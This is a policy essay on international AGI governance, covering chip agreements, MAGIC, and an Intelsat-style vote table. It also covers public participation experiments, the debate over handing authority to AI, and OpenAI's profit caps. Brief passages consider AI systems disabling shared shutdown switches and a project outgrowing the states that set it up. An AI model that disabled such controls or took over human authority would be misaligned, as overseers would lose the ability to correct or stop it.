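Belfield would enforce the rules through a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips. That could deter a small state from becoming a haven for unregulated developers. It would do little to restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and China would be less constrained because it makes some of its own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that enforcement tends to weaken during international tension, and that the industry might capture the inspectorate.

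Manufacturers could build chips that start a large training run only after several parties have approved it cryptographically. This would give other countries that are parties a veto over training, which is far stronger than a right to inspect. The United States would have to agree to this before the chips left the factory, and it has no obvious reason to do so unless it gets a similar veto over China.

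### From CERN to MAGIC

European states founded CERN because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them. The cost of training AI models is a similar reason for states to share an AI laboratory. The laboratory that Ho and colleagues describe would do only safety research, using models that developers agreed to provide. Developers might refuse, because a researcher with close access to a model may be able to copy it. Member states would learn more about AI from the laboratory, but they would gain no say over what companies release.

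A laboratory that built frontier systems itself would give its members much more, but Belfield considers CERN a poor model for it because CERN's research has little military use, so rivals can share it. Belfield judges a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, and instead proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies, similar to the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet. Belfield ranks this allied project against a private and a national one on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, and the low rank for feasibility may outweigh the others, because the project's other advantages depend on its being set up at all.

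The F-35 programme also shows the risk to junior partners. Partners get technology and contracts according to how much they pay, but after Turkey bought Russian air defences, the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 for doing so, even though Turkey had helped pay for the aircraft. A partner in an AGI project would need a right that the lead country couldn't withdraw over an unrelated dispute.

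*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most far-reaching proposal, in which MAGIC would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would require cloud providers to block any other training run above a set size, and would deny chips to countries that refused to take part. Researchers would work on an isolated network at a secure site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. They would first try to match existing systems using designs they could prove safe, and would stop if they failed. The first products would be scientific results, such as medical discoveries, which every member could have at almost no extra cost.

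A fixed limit on training compute can quickly go out of date. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations for MAGIC. Apertus, the Swiss public model, took about six times as many to train, so MAGIC's rules would have outlawed it even though it was well behind the frontier on release. Hausenloy and colleagues also expected to lower the limit as algorithms improved, which would cover more and more ordinary research.

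Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether the moratorium is politically feasible. Their lack of a voting rule is a more serious gap, because whoever controlled the votes would govern the world's only AGI. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, promises "democratic oversight" and would let work go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe and beneficial. Some of those leaders would be unelected, and the paper's outline doesn't settle what happens when the leaders disagree.

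The nearest precedent is the United States' 1946 proposal for an international authority to own or manage dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. A country behind in AI could object to MAGIC for the same reason if it had to stop training models while American companies kept the ones they already had.

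### How Intelsat divided its votes

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat, which owned the first global communications satellite system, as a complement to the more familiar models of CERN and the Manhattan Project. Intelsat's history shows that states can jointly build a technology that matters both commercially and strategically.

In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, and instructed it to build a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone companies and the public each owned half of its shares, and the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

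Members' votes depended on how much they were likely to use the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, so calls to places like Hawaii added to the American total. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, according to Forethought. New members could receive at most 17% between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. But the American share could not fall below 50.5%, so the United States kept its majority however many countries joined. The reported 60.1% is probably a little low, since reducing it by 17% gives 49.9%, while a starting share of 61% would give 50.6%.

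For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members as well as a majority. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points together, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over certain matters, such as budgets or launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

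The United States could have built the satellite system alone, but it chose partners because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. It also needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology. By joining, they got satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to the inventions, and contracts for their companies when the bids were competitive. They also got a promise that everyone would renegotiate the terms later.

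That promise turned out to be valuable, because the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. COMSAT lost its management role after a transition. Each country had one vote in a new assembly, while other bodies used weighted votes.

Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Domestic, regional and cable networks had taken much of its business, and the United States had less reason to court developing countries after the Cold War. Intelsat's richer members no longer saw much point in a public organisation. The founders of an AGI body should expect their interests to change too. They could require poorer members' consent to any privatisation, since a sale would give the new owners control of the AGI.

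### The same vote table for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AGI. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invest in proportion to their shares, own the models jointly and hire one or more existing developers to build them. Other countries and large companies could buy shares, but companies would have no votes.

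The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%, with half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages. Votes would be allocated by shareholding, but companies couldn't vote, so control would depend on who bought that 23%.

| Holder | Votes if states buy all 23% | Votes if it is unsold, or companies buy it all |
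|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 67.5% |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | 19.5% |
| Countries that agreed not to train frontier models | 10% | 13% |
| Other states that buy shares | 23% | 0% |

The right-hand column divides each holding by the 77% of shares that would carry votes. That figure includes the reserved 10%, although the draft treaty doesn't make clear whether those shares carry votes. If they don't, the American percentages are higher.

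Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether to publish its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If states bought all of the 23% of shares for sale, the United States would need almost 15 percentage points more from other states, which is nearly all that the other founders hold. But before any of those shares were sold, it would already have two thirds of the votes, and the founders' separate vote would be the only check on it. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four could block a release. The United States could also block one by itself because it would hold more than a third of the votes.

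Most other countries would get almost nothing. If every UN member qualified for the reserved shares, India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% of the total, less than the 1% of investment a country needs for a seat on the board of governors. Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any international control.

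The founders would also need a great deal of money. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, the United States would contribute $520 billion and the other eight founders would contribute $150 billion, an average of about $19 billion each. Somebody would also have to cover the reserved shares, whose holders apparently pay nothing.

Votes mean little if the host state can seize the computers, so the plan adds physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down all the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders. These safeguards might matter more than how the votes are divided. But a model has to be unlocked to run, so engineers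 would still have to stop the host from copying it while it was in use.

The plan would allow outside training runs of up to 10^27 operations without special approval. That is ten times Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny, so competitors could still build very capable models. The members could lower the limit, and would probably have to do so immediately to get the monopoly on AGI that the project depends on.

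### Speed, exclusion and theft

Intelsat's interim agreements took two years from the act of Congress, and the permanent ones took four more years of negotiation. An AGI project might take longer, because America's allies have more bargaining power than they did in 1964. ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan supply machines and chips that American developers can't yet get elsewhere, so their governments could hold out for better terms. Forethought replies that a small group could sign temporary terms first. It published its draft so that governments would have something to work from if the political mood suddenly changed. Preparing a draft is sensible, but the process won't be fast enough if Altman is right that OpenAI will have AGI by the end of 2026.

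A temporary agreement also depends on the strongest member giving up power later. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. An AGI might widen its owner's lead instead, and a country that no longer needed its partners could refuse to renegotiate. Forethought's draft requires permanent terms within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. A deadline before AGI would be safer for the smaller members, because they would still have something to bargain with.

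The designs disagree most about China. MAGIC could begin with the United States and China as joint champions, whereas Belfield wants an allied project to reach agreements with adversaries only at a late stage. Forethought would invite China to buy shares but not to be a founder, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Including China would reduce the danger of a race or a war, but the United States would be unlikely to share military technology with it. Belfield expects an allied project to alarm China less than a purely American one. That is doubtful, because a bloc that controls the chip supply and forbids others to train frontier models could look more threatening than one country doing the same.

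Poor countries would be free to join MAGIC, and Forethought's plan would give them a small income and cheap access to models in return for staying out of frontier AI. Ho and colleagues point out that access may not achieve much without electricity, skills and local businesses that can use it. Participation is also a problem, since only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government that can't afford technical staff would gain little from joining such a body.

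More partners also mean more people who could steal the weights. A reader who commented on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, the forum version of Forethought's report, thought a multinational project would find it hard or impossible to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might rule the idea out. Hausenloy and colleagues respond to such worries by citing the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people and kept its purpose secret from the public. But it didn't keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, and one of the most damaging spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, arrived with the British delegation. Forethought's choice of founders would help, because five of them already share intelligence, and splitting the weights would make a single traitor less useful.

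A single project also has no competitors with different methods to notice a danger its researchers overlook. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralising safety research could slow it down, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become more powerful than any of the states that signed up to it. Shared shutdown switches partly address this risk, but only if governments can use them before the project's staff or its AI systems can disable them.

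Joint control makes most sense as a replacement for a national monopoly, because other governments could then stop the host country from using an AGI alone. It is harder to justify where several regulated companies are still competing, since it would end that competition and slow down decisions. Forethought tentatively favours an international project but shares these worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. An inspectorate carries less of this risk, and states could set one up without first agreeing on who should own the technology.

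### Where governments and companies stand in late 2026

The main developers now say they want an international body. On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that such a body should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Altman and Pachocki did not say who would belong to the body or how it would make a company slow down. Their essay does not propose giving anyone rights over a system, and it is vaguer than OpenAI's 2023 proposal, which listed inspections, audits and limits on deployment.

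In July Altman suggested a forum led by the United States that would make the technology available to countries and companies that followed its rules. If the forum were created, participants would have a conditional right of access. The Commerce Department's order a few weeks earlier gives other countries reason to ask who could suspend that access.

By October, Altman was describing three possible outcomes to OpenAI's staff, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relays a report in The Information. The outcomes were an international inspectorate, a CERN-like merger of the leading laboratories, and one company shutting out all the others. Altman reportedly preferred the inspectorate, the only one of the three that would let both OpenAI and its competitors keep their own models.

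OpenAI has since given a practical reason for wanting inspectors. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and in November it said it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. An inspectorate could tell OpenAI whether they do. But the company's published proposals still rely on developers and governments agreeing on standards, and they don't provide for inspectors who could enter a laboratory uninvited.

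Governments have been no more specific. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight". HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* says he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. His term expires at the end of the year, so his successor will have to pursue the request. The request creates no rights, but a testing regime could if states gave the testers power to demand access.

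A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI benefits the public. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Leaders would not sign the compact until their summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Independent checks come closest to a right over an AI system, but so far they would not let anyone enter a data centre or delay a release.

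Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, agreeing to outside testing "where appropriate" and to warn each other about serious incidents, according to The Next Web. The words "where appropriate" appear to let a developer decline a test, so the call doesn't give outsiders a right to one. Neither the United States nor China signed.

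The United States' refusal to take part is the largest obstacle to all of these plans. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The United States also skipped the 2025 G20 summit and declined to join its declaration, which covered AI. However, the country planned to make AI a focus of its own G20 summit in 2026, according to Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Other countries could still sign the Manchester Compact and make independent testing a condition of selling AI in their markets. American developers would then have to accept inspectors or lose those customers, but the rule wouldn't apply to a system that a company kept for its own use.

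## Giving the public a direct say

In Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, India would receive less than 1% of the shares. If organisers instead picked 1,000 people at random worldwide, about 175 would be Indian and about 40 American. A random draw is one of several ways to give people a say in governing AGI without owning shares or acting through a government. Developers have tried some of these methods, though mostly on questions about how a chatbot should answer.

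### Assemblies, online forums, board seats and votes

The organisers of a citizens' assembly invite thousands of randomly chosen people. They then draw the members by lot from those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts over several weekends, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations.

What happens to a citizens' assembly's proposals depends on what its sponsor promised. In 2004 the government of British Columbia asked 160 citizens to recommend a voting system and promised in advance to hold a referendum on their choice, so it couldn't drop the proposal without a public vote. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote, just short of the 60% the government had required. France's president promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter" but then weakened or dropped many of them. Belgium convened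 60 randomly selected people to discuss AI in 2024, but they advised public authorities and had no power over any developer.

Online deliberation is cheaper and can include more people. On Polis, a widely used platform, participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that every group supports. Participants can't reply to one another, so they may never hear a good argument against their view. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University instead had 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discuss AI chatbots live in small online groups. Meta did not promise to follow their conclusions.

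Seats on a board give outsiders a continuing role and access to company papers. At companies with more than 2,000 workers in Germany, the law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the executives. The shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that stopped requiring some new companies to give workers a third of board seats. Companies that still had to do so invested more and paid similar wages, so worker directors apparently don't deprive a company of capital.

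An AI developer's employees are a poor substitute for the public. Many own stock in the company, and OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023. Users have less of a conflict of interest, but they are harder to organise. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, let internet users around the world elect five directors in 2000. It ended direct elections two years later, after critics warned that organised groups could capture them. A director elected by users would also owe a duty to the company, so they couldn't simply vote as users wished.

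In 2009 Facebook promised to obey any user vote on its terms if more than 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so the vote needed some 300 million participants to be binding, and the company went ahead with the changes. The threshold made the promise almost worthless, and a developer that offered a vote on its model's rules could easily set a similar one. Choosing participants by lot avoids this problem because nobody has to persuade millions of people to vote.

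### The experiments of 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. It said at the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now". Almost 1,000 teams applied.

Andrew Konya and colleagues, one of the ten teams, ran their process three times with the American public to write guidelines on how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Participants discussed each topic online, GPT-4 turned their points of agreement into draft clauses, and experts and the public revised the drafts before a final vote. Between 75% and 81% supported the guidelines, with at least 70% in every demographic group the team checked, including supporters of both main parties. A run took two weeks, involved over 1,500 people and cost around $10,000, which developers can afford.

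The Meaning Alignment Institute asked 500 Americans which values should guide a chatbot's advice on divisive subjects such as abortion. About 89% thought the outcome was fair, even if other participants had not judged their value the wisest. Perceived fairness matters more than agreement for a body that would govern AGI, because the losing side has to accept its decisions.

OpenAI set up a team to continue the work but did not commit itself to adopting anybody's guidelines.

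Anthropic went further by training a model on the public's principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support, and reworded them as instructions for training. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

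Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own principles. The two were about equally capable and helpful, but the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test. This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse. But the public's input had little effect on the product. Anthropic, which had no obligation to adopt any of the public's principles, used the public's model for research and in 2024 added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

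### OpenAI's collective alignment, step by step

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a process that goes from recruiting members of the public to changing the rules of a widely used model. Those rules are in the Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. The company had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

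For the 2025 study, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt, explained their ranking and wrote their own criteria. They didn't read the Model Spec, and the published method includes no discussion between participants. The exercise was therefore closer to a detailed opinion survey than to a citizens' assembly.

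OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time, which is less impressive if OpenAI was comparing responses in pairs, because a random ranking would then have scored 50%. The disagreements clustered on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they brought its ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher's method was slower but picked up subtler points. For example, it found that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal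 intent.

OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest "based on principle or feasibility". The reviewers considered risks that participants couldn't see in a single conversation, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI didn't take the final wording back to participants, so nobody knows whether they would have approved it.

OpenAI could therefore ignore any result. It also warned that public proposals were less likely to succeed the higher a rule stood in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the top rules, which users and business customers can't override. OpenAI did publish the data and admit most of these limitations, including that such an automated process might not be legitimate enough.

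OpenAI can overrule the survey it uses for collective alignment, so the survey doesn't help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used", although *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to do so. The Model Spec also doesn't determine who may use an AGI, who profits from it or whether OpenAI should release it.

### Who people want in control

Opinion polls are a weaker form of participation, but they are the best evidence of whom the public would trust, at least in the United States. The answers depend heavily on the options each poll offers. The table compares surveys from Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle's *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), which reports a Fox News poll, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026).

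| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | On increasingly capable AI systems, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" came first. Most who chose an institution picked a multinational or public–private partnership |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | "Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI" | International scientific organisations, then national regulators, independent scientific organisations and AI companies |
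| Balara | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | The tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 respondents, February–March 2026 | Whether the federal or state governments "should take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence" | Federal government 52% |

The tech industry came first in the Fox News poll largely because voters who wanted government oversight had to split their support among three answers. The two levels of government together received 50%, not counting the president. Neither Fox News nor Sargent and colleagues offered a panel of ordinary citizens as an option, so their results can't show whether people would want one.

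Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have distrusted every institution on the list. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that month for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the most common view was that companies and the government should manage AI together.

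In the Bryson Gillette survey, people who knew least about what AI can do were the most likely to leave decisions to the companies that build it, while better-informed people preferred scientific organisations. This suggests that an assembly's members might trust developers less after hearing the evidence. The survey's questions deserve some caution, though, because its sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for strict limits on AI.

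### What critics say, and how far developers can answer them

Critics usually complain that developers consult the public without giving it any power, and that complaint could be made about every experiment above. OpenAI replies that participants judged single conversations and couldn't weigh wider risks, so somebody had to review their proposals. That is reasonable, but it only justifies letting developers reject particular proposals for stated reasons, not giving them complete discretion. A developer could promise in advance to adopt any rule that wins, say, 70% support in every major group, unless its safety committee publishes a reason for refusing. Konya and colleagues' guidelines would have met that threshold.

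Small samples can mislead by chance. For a random sample of n people on an evenly divided question, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.25 / n),

which gives roughly 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 10 for 100. If 52% of the public favours a proposal, a random assembly of 100 will contain a majority against it about three times in ten, before anybody has said a word. Requiring two thirds of the members to agree nearly removes this risk, because an evenly divided public would produce such a lopsided assembly only about once in a thousand draws.

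However, enlarging a biased sample doesn't remove its bias. People without internet access, spare time or good English are missing from most of the experiments, and they may already have the least influence over AI. To include them, organisers can pay members, provide interpreters and lend equipment, as many citizens' assemblies do. Defenders can also fairly point out that any of these samples represents the world's population much better than the four founders who can decide a general shareholder vote at Anthropic.

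Whoever writes the questions can influence the answers. OpenAI chose the prompts in 2025. Anthropic's approach was better because participants wrote their own statements, though its researchers still decided which ones were relevant. An independent organiser could set the agenda and choose the experts, but it would need secure funding, because an organiser hoping for another contract from the developer has a reason to avoid awkward questions.

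No developer in these experiments asked whether it should build AGI at all. In a policy brief for Harvard's Ash Center, Lazar and Pascal ask whether the pursuit of AGI is "the kind of aim democracies should allow". Many people would say no, at least for systems beyond AGI. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed in September 2026 opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents to the 2025 survey thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

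Developers can answer that one company's decision to stop would achieve little while others continued, and that a ban is a matter for legislatures. These are good reasons not to let a company's own panel decide whether development should stop, but not reasons to avoid asking the panel for its view. A panel that could discuss only how a chatbot should behave might even do harm by giving the impression that the public had approved the whole project.

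An assembly that meets over several weekends is also too slow to decide whether to halt a dangerous system in an emergency, and its members would need a lot of help to judge a technical safety test. It is better suited to setting standing rules, such as which uses of an AGI nobody may sell or what a developer must show before release. A smaller expert body could then apply those rules when a decision is urgent.

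### Whether people should hand decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should keep the final say. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 25 November, cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, people will die if it is not allowed to decide.

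Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei told The New York Times that people would want to hand decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake. He also described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. He said, too, that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

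Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. His post, reprinted in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, compares government by AI to autocracy. He wrote that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, even if autocrats did make faster or better decisions. He did not address what his employees believe. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

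His competitors had already taken a similar position. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". He also said offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

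All three therefore reject government by AI. Amodei distinguishes this from letting an AI complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He has mixed views about handing such tasks to AI, and he accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate as much as everyone else's. He has a point, since OpenAI and Meta are also building systems that do more and more work unsupervised.

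The distinction is sound but hard to apply. People have delegated a task if they set its goal, can check the result and can take the job back. If they can no longer do these things, they have given up authority, even if the law says they still have it. A parliament might let an AI draft the budget but itself keep the right to vote on it. If nobody in parliament could still write a budget or find the errors in one, the vote would be a formality. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears this kind of loss, in which people no longer understand the finance, politics or science around them.

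AI development may reach that point first. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to the company's share-offering documents. Amodei wrote that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. He didn't specify where the limit should be, as The Straits Times notes.

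The case for handing authority to AI also relies too much on examples like self-driving cars. Engineers can show that self-driving cars are safer by counting crashes, and nearly everyone wants fewer crashes. Nobody can show in the same way that an AI is better at setting taxes or deciding whether to go to war, because people disagree about what a good result would be.

Public opinion mostly favours human control of AI. About eight in ten American adults think it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) similarly describes people as fairly comfortable with AI having a role as long as it doesn't make the final decision.

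In late 2025, however, the pollster Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, asked likely voters aged 18 to 39 about a much more radical proposal, to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI control most public policy (The Washington Times, 2025). Forty-one percent supported it and 49% opposed it, according to Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025). Heartland's Donald Kendal attributed the result to young voters' belief that the present system is failing them. If he is right, many supporters were probably expressing anger at politicians more than confidence in AI, but a candidate could still win votes with such a proposal.

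Amodei wrote that no single decision-maker should settle how much to automate, and that society, governments, companies and individual consumers would each decide some of it. Companies now make most of these decisions by releasing products. A legislature could require any public body that gives an important decision to an AI to keep staff who can still make that decision themselves. It could also make the AI's authority expire after a few years unless the public votes to renew it. A citizens' assembly would be well suited to review how the arrangement has worked before each vote, since its members aren't seeking re-election or selling a product.

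## Dividing the income from AGI

Most people will never sit in a citizens' assembly or vote at an AI company's shareholder meeting, but they could still receive part of AGI's income, just as Alphabet's Class C shareholders profit from the company without a vote. A scheme for sharing that income has to specify how much the developer pays, who gets the money and what triggers a payment. A payment triggered only by enormous profits may arrive years after people have lost their jobs.

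### OpenAI's profit caps

When OpenAI took investors' money in 2019, it capped their returns. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe to investors and staff, so by its own forecast most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

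OpenAI's 100x profit cap applied only to the first investors. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps, and that Microsoft was not in the first round. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investments. The post also cites 2023 reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged.

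Such a rise would have greatly weakened the caps. A cap of 100 times the original investment that grows by 20% a year exceeds 600 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty. If an investment was below its cap in 2025 and grew by less than 20% a year afterwards, it would never reach the cap, so the nonprofit would receive no excess from it.

In October 2025 OpenAI removed its caps on investors' returns. Altman had argued that they no longer suited a field with many AGI developers. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* notes that a cap costs investors money only if the company does extraordinarily well, so they had little reason to fight it unless they thought OpenAI might do that well. It also quotes the economist Luigi Zingales, who thought a 100-fold cap hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise money. He was probably right, but a lower cap could put investors off. Someone who bought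 shares at a $500 billion valuation with a five-fold cap would gain nothing more once the company was worth over $2.5 trillion.

Mowshowitz makes a better objection in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, which is that OpenAI could have sold new shares without caps and kept the caps on returns from money it had already received. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and Microsoft had an obvious interest in getting its own cap lifted.

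### A cap compared with a stake

Under the old structure, the nonprofit had the right to all profits above the caps and about 2% of the equity, according to 2023 reporting cited by Not For Private Gain. In exchange, it received 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares.

An illustrative example shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Suppose investors put in $10 billion, all of it with a 100-fold cap, so they take the first $1 trillion that OpenAI ever pays out. If P is the total payout in trillions of dollars, the nonprofit receives

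P − 1 under the cap (or nothing, if P is below 1), and 0.26 × P with the stake.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's income under the cap | Nonprofit's income from a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The two are equal when P − 1 = 0.26 × P, which gives P = 1 / 0.74, or about $1.35 trillion. The stake is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes only a very successful company. Above $1.35 trillion the cap is better, and its advantage grows quickly, because the nonprofit would keep every further dollar under the cap but only 26 cents under the stake. The caps therefore protected the public mainly in case OpenAI captured a vast part of the world's future wealth, an outcome Altman once called "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

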